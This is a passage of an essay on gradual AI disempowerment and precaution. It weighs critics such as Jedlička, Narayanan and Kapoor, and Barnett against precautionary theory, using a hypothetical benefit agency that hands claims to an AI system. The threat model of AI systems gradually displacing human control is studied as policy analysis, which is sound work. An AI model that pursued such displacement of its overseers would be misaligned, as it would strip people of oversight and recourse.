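At the housing-benefit agency, no manager ever restores a check. Suppose instead that after every tenth change, a newspaper reports on families whose claims the AI system wrongly refused, and the agency responds by restoring half of the checks it has lost so far. After the first restoration, staff cover 91% of claims. However long the hand-overs continue, the share never falls below 69%, so the agency can always survive an outage, even if nobody knows that the danger lies at 60%. Some critics of the gradual accounts think that real societies usually have something like this newspaper.

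### Jedlička's missing feedback

Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room is too warm. Positive feedback makes a change larger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a shriek. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. count only positive feedback, which makes AI's harms worse. In his view, the societies they describe slide toward catastrophe with hardly anyone fighting back.

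He blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

Jedlička's charge is partly unfair, since Kasirzadeh's zigzag includes recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect voters and protesters to fail. He is more convincing when he says that both accounts treat resistance briefly, although it has accompanied most large technological changes.

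### What would slow the slide, and what would make it abrupt

Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could redirect a gradual change. They do not all work as brakes.

The first is how people interpret events. They respond to what they believe is happening, so a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Likewise, if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, people will still be angry at AI. That anger can slow adoption, but it may not arise when it is needed, because people who think a system is harmless will not object to the harm it does.

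Beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička thinks that the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. He also expects counter-mobilisation by AI companies, their employees and others whose income depends on AI. Change slows down if the two sides bargain, but it could become violent and sudden if they radicalise each other. The Luddites are good evidence that people resist but weaker evidence that resistance works, because Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and the machines stayed.

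Lock-in, by contrast, mostly hinders correction. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway track, and later builders had to accept the result. Early choices about AI models, data and rules may be as hard to undo. Lock-in would help only if those choices were good. For example, a law could give every benefit claimant the right to a human decision before agencies dismiss the staff who can make one.

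Differences between political systems are a more dependable check. The European Union has stronger job protection and social security than the United States, and China's Communist Party can intervene directly in its economy. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A country that adopted AI slowly would show the others what they had given up, which could help them correct for the shifting baseline. However, Jedlička expects rivalry between the blocs, which could push them all to adopt AI faster.

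The last pair, reactance and attachment, comes from psychology. Reactance is the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away, and it could turn people against AI systems that monitor or direct them. Attachment works the other way, because adults who bond with an AI companion may defend it against regulators. In a study that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Reactance also depends on people feeling a loss, so a 2% cut in checks may provoke nobody. Resentment may then come all at once, after an incident shows how much the cuts add up to.

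### The social singularity

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" to mean a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in social life that people bring about because they expect that point to arrive. Governments, investors and workers begin to act as if very advanced AI were certain, and their actions change how AI develops. The response has to be strong enough to redirect the technology or change how people govern it, so ordinary protests and slow regulation do not qualify.

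A forecast could be self-defeating, because people who believe it may prevent what it predicts. Forecasts may also help with the problem of small steps, because a prediction that machines will take control may well prompt protests that the agency's 17th hand-over would not. It is less clear whether these protests would help the agency's claimants, since a movement against superintelligence might ignore benefit offices.

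A social singularity would not necessarily be a correction. Jedlička says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning. His argument therefore widens the range of plausible futures more than it shows that the good ones are likely. He gives no probabilities and thinks the timing would be very hard to predict, so officials could not plan around such an event.

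### Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even where nobody resists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, not that it is minor.

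Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly. Products take longer wherever mistakes have serious consequences, which is why self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development. Adoption is slower still, because workers have to change their habits and much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity. Factories benefited only after their owners had reorganised the buildings, the work and the hiring. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too.

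They also think that careless use of AI tends to lose money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do, monitoring them and auditing the results. At the benefit agency, staff who no longer decided claims might check samples of the system's decisions. That would catch errors, but it might not give the staff enough practice to decide claims themselves if the system were unavailable for a week.

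Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample in the same essay. Social media companies have used AI to choose what people see for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that market pressure did not align those companies' revenues with the public good and that regulators were slow. They attribute the difference from cars to how easily people can trace the harm. A car crash happens at a known time and place and involves a car from a known manufacturer, whereas researchers still disagree about how social media has affected its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Incremental risks mostly resemble those of social media, so their optimism is weakest for gradual harm.

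Gradual change gives people time to respond, but also time to get used to the loss, as happened with the fisheries scientists Pauly described.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that gradual harm happens. If AI is a normal technology, they write, inequality, mass surveillance, lost trust and a weaker press matter far more than a machine takeover. They note two differences from Kasirzadeh's view. Her account still relies largely on attackers, while they worry about companies pursuing profit in the usual way. They also think such harms are unlikely to be existential, though "still extremely serious".

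### What they concede about fast progress

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but say those institutions need serious reform.

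They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. One of their reasons is a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The argument does not depend on that gap lasting, because even a system that designed excellent drugs would have to wait for clinical trials.

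Kapoor and colleagues then ask how to make drug testing faster, because they want people to get the benefits. But if slow adoption gives society time to notice and correct harm, removing the bottlenecks that slow it leaves less time. They would have to answer that reform can remove the delays that protect nobody and keep those that protect people, and someone would have to judge which is which in each case.

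### Resilience, the neglected defence

Because they expect surprises, Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on resilience, which they treat as preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Their 2025 essay groups the possible measures into four kinds:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency rules;
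- setting up early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading power over AI, for example through open models and several competing regulators.

They think the first three kinds would help whatever AI turns out to be. They recommend the fourth more cautiously, because open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The main precedent in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) is cybersecurity. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the defence was to pay people who reported flaws, test software automatically and fix it faster, without restricting access to computers. For the benefit agency, the equivalent might be to switch the system off for a week each year and have staff decide claims. The agency would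 learn whether it could cope without the system, and would not need to know which of the 30 changes had done the damage.

These writers oppose most restrictions on AI that rest on anticipated harm, but building resilience is still action before the harm is proved, so it meets the broad definition of precaution. It also depends on governments that plan ahead. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on it as underwhelming. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the United States is bad at all of this. This is a problem for the view that societies correct themselves, because societies have so far mostly failed to make the repair these writers most want.

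### People who own property but do not work

Another objection is that people would not lose their influence even if AI replaced human workers. In a January 2025 online comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett pointed out that many retired people live comfortably on savings and investments. In a lawful society, people could own land and companies and trade with AI systems. The law could protect them from a much stronger group, just as it now protects each individual from everybody else.

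Barnett went further and questioned whether a loss of relative power is bad. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats lived no worse and most other people lived better. He added that AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

The post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives a more detailed economic argument that human owners would still collect the profits. If AI systems earned wages, competition from newly built ones might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners would not need to understand the economy, because AI systems could invest for them. Another participant in the debate on Kulveit and colleagues observed that shareholders already profit from companies they barely follow.

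Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked whether people's investments would earn as much as those of AI systems. Small differences in returns add up over time. If the law let AI systems own property, and people began with 99% of all capital, growing at 5% a year while the AI systems' capital grew at 8%, the AI systems would own half of all capital after about 163 years. If the AI systems' capital grew at 15%, this would take about 51 years. The reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* would be that people with loyal AI advisers should earn the same returns as anybody else, so the disagreement is about whether the advisers would be loyal.

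Turner also asked how the law would bind something far more capable than the people who wrote it, and compared people to chimpanzees trying to keep humans out of their forest with laws. A more ordinary worry is that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without jobs she would have nothing else to live on.

The objection refutes the claim that people must lose all influence once nobody needs their labour, but it applies much less to people who own nothing. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* says that only a small fraction of people would hold significant capital, and concludes that economic power would become highly concentrated. The agency's claimants would be among those without significant capital, and would depend on taxes that the owners might prefer not to pay.

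### Meatpacking and leaded petrol

Societies have corrected gradual harms before, at very different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor list American meatpacking among the industries in which competition drove safety down until regulation stopped it. Kulveit and colleagues fear similar competitive pressure. Around 1880 European governments began to ban American pork because they feared a parasitic worm, and in 1891 Congress strengthened inspection, chiefly to protect exports. American shoppers got comparable protection in 1906, when Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act within months of the publication of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago packing houses.

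That success took about 25 years. It also addressed the concerns of groups with bargaining power, since foreign governments could refuse the meat and shoppers could stop buying it. Sinclair had written *The Jungle* to win sympathy for the workers, who had neither option, and the United States had no general federal law on workplace safety until 1970.

Societies took far longer to correct the harm from leaded petrol. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. Sales stopped for about a year, until a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Each tankful added only a trace of lead to the air. For the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research, and its leading scientist treated the lead in people's blood as natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the usual level was far above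 the natural one, and that doctors had therefore been measuring harm against a contaminated baseline. The American government began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The correction worked, but children who had already suffered brain damage did not recover. People knew from the start that lead was poisonous, so ignorance does not explain the delay. The company that profited had more influence over the evidence than the people who breathed the fumes.

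Two cases cannot show how often societies correct gradual harm, and even a long list of successes would be misleading. Jedlička himself warns of survivorship bias, noting that societies have often escaped technological traps but that this does not guarantee they will escape the next one.

### When the means of correction wear away

AI might weaken the people who would have to correct it, whereas packing houses never made newspaper readers less able to read or shoppers less able to refuse meat. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that an institution loses some of its capacity for judgement each time it bypasses people, and that people eventually lack the expertise and social standing to contest a machine's decision, even though they can still vote.

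Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue more broadly that society has already lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently. They say that people find the destructive uses of a new technology sooner than the constructive ones, and that laws and norms then have to catch up. But the United States took 73 years to ban leaded petrol, mostly before people had home computers, which casts doubt on the idea that society used to be better at handling such shocks.

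The narrower claim is harder to dismiss. Hollywood writers were able to stop productions in 2023 because studios needed scripts. A strike by workers whom AI could replace would cost their employer little. Workers therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they have the least evidence of harm, which is a form of Collingridge's dilemma. AI could also help people challenge decisions. A claimant might use it to draft an appeal, and a journalist might use it to find a pattern in thousands of refusals. The outcome depends on whether people gain these abilities faster than they lose their bargaining power.

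Suppose the newspaper loses reporters and the agency finds it harder to rehire experienced staff, so that the first scandal restores half of the lost checks, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. The share of claims checked then falls below 60% at change 38, only 12 changes later than it would have without any corrections. Yet just after change 30, this agency would look much like the one whose corrections keep their strength, with staff checking 66% of claims rather than 71%.

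## The case for acting before harm is proved

Just after change 30, nobody could have proved that the agency with fading corrections would fail at change 38. People who favour precaution think that gradual harm usually puts officials in this position, and that they should therefore act on evidence that falls short of proof. The argument has four premises:

1. The possible harm is serious.
2. It may be irreversible.
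3. Proof may arrive only after the change has become irreversible.
4. Acting early costs less than repairing the damage later.

The argument depends on all of these conditions. Waiting for better evidence would be sensible if a government could cheaply undo a serious harm, or if clear warning signs appeared early enough to act on.

When change is gradual, proof of harm is more likely to come late, because a hidden threshold gives no warning. The change is also more likely to become irreversible, because dependence grows with every step. But gradual change gives people more time to react, and the early steps are easy to reverse. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to measure the right thing. Anyone at the agency who recorded the share of claims that staff check would have seen it falling for years, but could not have learned from that record that the danger lay at 60%.

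The agency pays for prevention whatever happens, but it pays for repairs only if the harm occurs, so prevention can cost less than repair and still not be worthwhile. Spending $2 million to prevent $40 million of damage is worthwhile only if the chance of that damage is above 5%, and nobody knows the chance for most of AI's gradual harms.

### What an open option is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that even someone with no particular dislike of risk has a reason to hold back from an irreversible choice, because keeping her options open lets her use what she learns later.

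Suppose the agency could dismiss its last trained staff and save $10 million in each of two periods. There is a 40% chance that it will need them in the second period, in which case their absence would cost $40 million. By the end of the first period, the agency will know whether it will need them. Once they have gone, it cannot replace them.

| Choice | If the staff prove unnecessary (60%) | If the staff prove necessary (40%) | Expected result |
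|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss them now | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $20 million | Gain of $4 million |
| Never dismiss them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then decide | Gain of $10 million | 0 | Gain of $6 million |

An official who compared only the first two rows would dismiss the staff. Waiting is better than either, because the agency gives up one period's savings but avoids the large loss. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the extra value of keeping the staff when the agency can act on what it learns, which here is $6 million. In this example, the prospect of learning means that holding back is justified once the chance of harm reaches one in three, rather than one in two.

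The result depends on how hard the decision is to undo. If the agency could rehire and retrain its staff for less than $25 million, it would do better to dismiss them now. The result also depends on the agency learning something while it waits. If it could discover the harm only by dismissing the staff, it would gain nothing by waiting. The assumption of learning while waiting also matters in Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's economic model of adopting a transformative technology.

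People can easily overlook the value of the option when change is gradual. An agency that dismisses two or three officers at a time loses a little of its ability to change course with each departure. Budgets don't show these losses, so reviewers don't see the $6 million at stake.

### Early warnings and false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) offers some historical evidence on whether proof tends to arrive too late. It collects 14 case studies of hazards that people were slow to control. Reports of injuries from radiation began in 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. According to the report's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, effective action often came decades after a problem was identified, and in some cases more than a century after.

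Part of the delay came from starting research late. After BSE, or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in 1986, three years passed before anyone began to study whether cows gave it to their calves, which they did. Many thought BSE had come from scrapie, a related sheep disease, but research into whether cattle could catch scrapie began only in 1996. Meanwhile the government reassured the public by pointing to a lack of evidence, though nobody was looking for any. The editors describe this as misreading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". An agency that has never tried to work for a week without its AI system could make the same mistake about how much it depends on that system.

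The most relevant lesson for gradual AI risk is that people can sometimes tell that a change will be hard to reverse before they know what harm it will do. Until 1974 nobody suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. But chemists already knew that CFCs last a long time and spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Likewise, the agency can find out how long it takes to train a claims officer without knowing whether it will ever need one. Precaution can start with the changes that would be hardest to reverse.

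The case studies give less support to the premise that early action is cheaper. The contributors found assessing costs and benefits the hardest part of their task, and the editors did not attempt a general comparison.

A more serious problem is how the editors chose the cases. In all of them, people ignored a warning and harm followed. Such a collection can show that delay is sometimes disastrous, but not how often early warnings turn out to be right. Maynard, in a review also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, thought a few cases, including benzene in petrol, were more controversial than the rest. The editors did invite industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but found no suitable ones.

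The agency's second volume addressed this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation and others had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that it did not exist. Four cases qualified:

- the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came;
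- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on food irradiation;
- the response to a disease of maize, southern corn leaf blight, in 1971.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the others were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or measures that had reduced one risk but created another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

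The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary on Cambridge Network's website, objected that this definition is too narrow and leaves much to the judgement of those who apply it. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine scare supports the first complaint. Hansen and Tickner do not count it because no regulator restricted the vaccine, yet frightened parents refused it and some of their children caught dangerous diseases. The unsettled cases matter even more, because if all of them proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to about 33, more than a third of the list.

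Even a correct count would not give a failure rate, because the 88 cases came largely from a few critical books and articles and are not a sample of all precautionary rules. A fairer test would take every such rule from a given decade and count how many prevented real harm. The two volumes show that proof can come too late, but they do not show how often precaution is unnecessary. Unnecessary precautions can harm people as well as waste money, since the swine flu campaign led to some deaths.

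### Gardiner's conditions

Since some alarms are false, officials need a way to decide which ones justify action. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The agency's worst outcome is a loss of $20 million if it dismisses its staff now, and no loss if it waits. Maximin therefore favours waiting, however small the chance of ever needing the staff.

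To avoid such results, Gardiner restricted the rule, using criteria from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions under which he thinks people should follow it:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
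- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance. A homeowner pays a modest sum to rule out a ruinous loss, and does not much mind that she would have been richer without the policy.

Gradual AI harms meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Nobody has a reliable probability for the permanent loss of human influence, and most people would find that outcome unacceptable. Whether the threat is realistic is more open to dispute. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, observes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that precaution needs a realistic threat and not "a far-fetched fantasy". The account by Kulveit and colleagues starts from ordinary commercial pressure, which makes it more realistic, but its last stage has no precedent.

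The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A general slowdown would fail it, because people with untreatable illnesses care a great deal about what AI might add to medicine. A slowdown in one country might not guarantee an acceptable minimum either, because other countries could keep developing AI. A narrower precaution, such as a government keeping enough trained officials to pay benefits by hand, meets these conditions better. The government would give up little except some money, and would rule out at least one bad outcome.

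### Steel's test of consistency

Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When people can avoid a catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they should do so under nearly every sensible rule, so the conditions don't help with harder cases.

In the agency's case, waiting has the best expected result. It also has the least bad worst outcome, so maximin favours it. Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest, favours it too. Now suppose that the absence of trained staff would cost $25 million instead of $40 million. Dismissing them could then lose $5 million overall, so maximin still favours waiting. But minimax regret now favours dismissal, because waiting could fall $10 million short of the best result and dismissal only $5 million short. A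 defender of precaution therefore has to say which rule to follow, since the original figures favour waiting under all three.

Steel, a philosopher of science, also wants to answer a common objection to precaution. Critics say that its weak versions are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting, and that its strong versions are self-defeating, because precautions carry risks too. A rule against any activity that might cause serious harm would forbid banning AI as well as using it.

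Steel's answer has three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against a serious threat. Second, anyone who applies the principle must specify the harm, the strength of evidence required and the precaution. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same standard of harm and evidence does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

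Steel would have officials choose a safety target and then look for the lowest standard of evidence that gives a consistent result. Suppose the agency's target is that no claimant should wait more than a month for a decision. A rule against anything that might cause a longer wait would be inconsistent, because switching off the AI system might also create a backlog. The agency could instead require evidence from a practice week without AI. If staff fell behind that week, and no comparable evidence suggested that a reserve of trained staff would delay payments, the rule would support keeping a reserve. Efficiency would then favour the cheapest adequate one, which might be yearly refresher training for people in other jobs.

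Larger precautions have more trouble passing the consistency test. A body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide halt to AI might itself escape public control, causing the loss of influence that the halt was meant to prevent. Supporters could still pass the test if they had better evidence for the danger of AI than critics had for the danger of the halt, but not by arguing that any possibility of disaster is enough to justify a halt.

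The economist Alan Randall thinks a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less people should require before they adopt it. On that view, the agency needs very little evidence to justify a practice week, because the week would show how many trained staff it needs.

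### Cumulative impacts in American law

Gardiner's and Steel's tests both require a serious threat. None of the agency's 30 changes is a serious threat on its own, so a reviewer who assessed them one at a time would never have reason to apply either test. Environmental lawyers have faced this problem for decades.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, American federal agencies must prepare a detailed statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a body within the White House, issued regulations requiring agencies to consider the effect of an action when added to past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. Under the regulations, such cumulative impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. The regulations also barred agencies from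 dividing a significant project into parts to make it look insignificant.

Under a similar rule, the person who reviewed change 5 at the benefit agency would have to report that staff would now check 90% of claims and that the changes still planned would lower this to 55%, rather than report only a 2% cut. This would settle a question that the Wingspread text left open, by applying the burden to the whole series. But the rule would not show her where the danger lay or allow her to block the change. The Act requires agencies to consider environmental effects but does not dictate what they decide. It also covers only federal actions, and private companies make many of the decisions to adopt AI.

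The American rule has changed repeatedly since 2020:

| Date | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The council repealed the definition of cumulative impact and told agencies generally to ignore effects that were remote in time or place |
| April 2022 | The council restored the 1978 definition |
| February 2025 | The council issued an interim rule that removed all of its regulations under the Act |
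| January 2026 | The council made the removal final, without changes |

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records the 2022 restoration and the removal that followed. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives a legal reason for the removal that has no bearing on whether small effects add up. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1977 executive order the council had relied on, and the council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without the order.

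Separately, the Supreme Court narrowed environmental review in May 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable judgements about how much to review. It also allowed the agency that approved a railway in Utah to leave out the effects of separate oil projects the line would serve.

The law firm Pillsbury explains that each federal agency's own procedures are now the main framework. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that the Department of the Interior dropped its requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects but does not use the word "cumulative". Agencies may therefore still add up small effects, but no government-wide regulation requires them to.

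The 1978 rule lasted for 42 years, which shows that lawyers can write accumulated harm into a workable regulation. It also had drawbacks. The Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking longer and longer to write ever longer reviews, and the list of foreseeable future actions has no natural end. Under a similar rule, a benefit office that wanted to buy one chatbot might have to forecast ten years of purchases. It could keep the work manageable by reviewing its whole plan once, before the first change, and then checking each later change against the total.

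### The claim that international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments are legally obliged to take precautions against the worst outcomes of AI. They hold that precaution is a general principle of international law that covers threats to human existence. Human rights law also requires states to take active steps to protect life, as well as to refrain from killing. They conclude that because AI may threaten everyone's life, states must regulate it without waiting for scientific certainty.

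They cite a 2022 survey as evidence that the threat is credible. In it, over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They think existing laws do not meet the obligation. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI address safety and human rights, but neither deals directly with extinction.

The claim about general international law is the weakest part of the argument. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, report that lawyers disagree about whether precaution belongs to customary law, which can bind states even without a treaty. The European Union did write the principle into a treaty, but when Garnett and Parsons examined 15 pieces of legislation and court decisions, they found that lawmakers did not consistently follow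 the European Commission's own criteria for precautionary measures. Judges were more consistent, and required plausible evidence of a hazard.

The argument also fits some gradual harms better than others. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would kill a great many people, so a duty to protect life could apply to it. Under gradual disempowerment, people might live long and comfortable lives without any say in how society runs. The right to vote and take part in public affairs would fit that harm better, but Druzin and colleagues base their case on the right to life.

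## The case against slowing adoption

A duty to protect life covers the lives that AI might save as well as those it might endanger. If the housing-benefit agency kept a manual check on every claim, some families might lose their homes while they waited for a decision. People who oppose slowing the adoption of AI argue that caution also harms people, and that governments write bad rules when they do not yet understand the harm they want to prevent. They also doubt that one country's caution achieves much if others keep adopting AI quickly.

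### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent. This version calls for regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He counts the Wingspread text as an example. Because every option carries risks, including regulation, he wrote that the strong version leads "in no direction at all".

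His earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), examines the American government's 2001 decision on whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit would cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. That expense could also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. The lowest estimate Sunstein cites is one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, so the new limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. At another estimate, $50 million per death, it would cause four. Sunstein does not endorse either figure, but anyone who counts speculative risks has to count these too, and would then have to reject both limits.

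A precaution can also do harm by withholding a benefit, as when slow testing keeps a good drug from patients, or by leading people to use something worse. Sunstein thinks people overlook these harms because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and because they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. Plane crashes get far more attention than heat waves. This explanation does not fit gradual AI harm very well, because a slow loss of trained staff is more like a heat wave. It does not come easily to mind, so people would worry about it too little. Sunstein accepts that officials may neglect distant risks and that a precautionary principle can help correct this, but he points out that they may also neglect the people a new technology would help.

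The usual reply is to adopt a weaker principle. Sunstein himself calls weak versions such as the Rio text "unobjectionable and important". According to a review in *America* magazine, *Laws of Fear* proposes an anti-catastrophe principle that limits precaution to potentially catastrophic hazards. A principle limited to catastrophic or irreversible harm does not forbid everything, because most side effects of regulation are neither. The agency could apply it by treating the permanent loss of its trained staff as more serious than a queue it could clear in a month.

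This reply works only when just one of the options risks catastrophe. If both do, the precaution fails Steel's consistency test. For example, a nuclear accident could be a catastrophe, but so could the climate change from burning coal instead. Officials then still have to compare the two risks, as Sunstein wanted.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Breast cancer screening is a well-documented example of what AI can add to medicine. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women. For half of them, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read the scan, and helped the radiologists find cancers.

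In a trial of breast cancer screening, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. For every 1,000 women with cancer, AI would help find about 67 more cases at screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. An earlier analysis of the same trial, described in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

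The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that AI was not much worse, and they did. They measured cancers, not deaths, so the results don't show how many lives the system would save. The results also can't show whether radiologists would stay as skilled after many years of reading fewer scans.

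The first women joined the trial in April 2021, so a health service that waited for the main result went without the system for nearly five years. The wait probably delayed some women's diagnoses. But in 2021 nobody knew that the system would work this well, and a worse one could have missed cancers on the same scale. The trial is therefore a better argument for starting such tests early than for skipping them. It is also a strong argument against a general slowdown of AI, which would delay a useful screening tool along with everything else.

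Caution about nuclear power, an earlier technology, did harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Officials would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to conclude that the policy was worth it.

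After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all of its nuclear reactors, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that people used less heating as a result, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident, but this comparison is less secure than the finding about heating. They attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cited a projection of 130 from radiation, a total of 1,362. The shutdown's death toll is higher only if the estimate for these cities, which hold 28% of the population, also applies to part of the rest of Japan. The evacuation was also itself a precaution. The abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear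 Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about deaths in cold weather but omits the comparison.

These cases differ from slowing AI adoption because both countries closed plants that people already relied on, and something worse replaced them. A hospital that delays an AI system keeps the two radiologists it already has, so its patients miss out on an improvement but do not face a new hazard. The cases become more alike as adoption proceeds. If the benefit agency had already dismissed its staff, switching off the AI system would leave claimants without a service, much as closing a reactor left Germany with coal. This is a reason to take precautions early, when they do less harm.

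The German case also supports some of the concern about gradual harm. Officials closed reactors in response to a sudden accident and accepted more air pollution, which kills people a few at a time and gets less news coverage. Better measurement of gradual harm might have led them to keep the reactors open.

### Liability and medical implants

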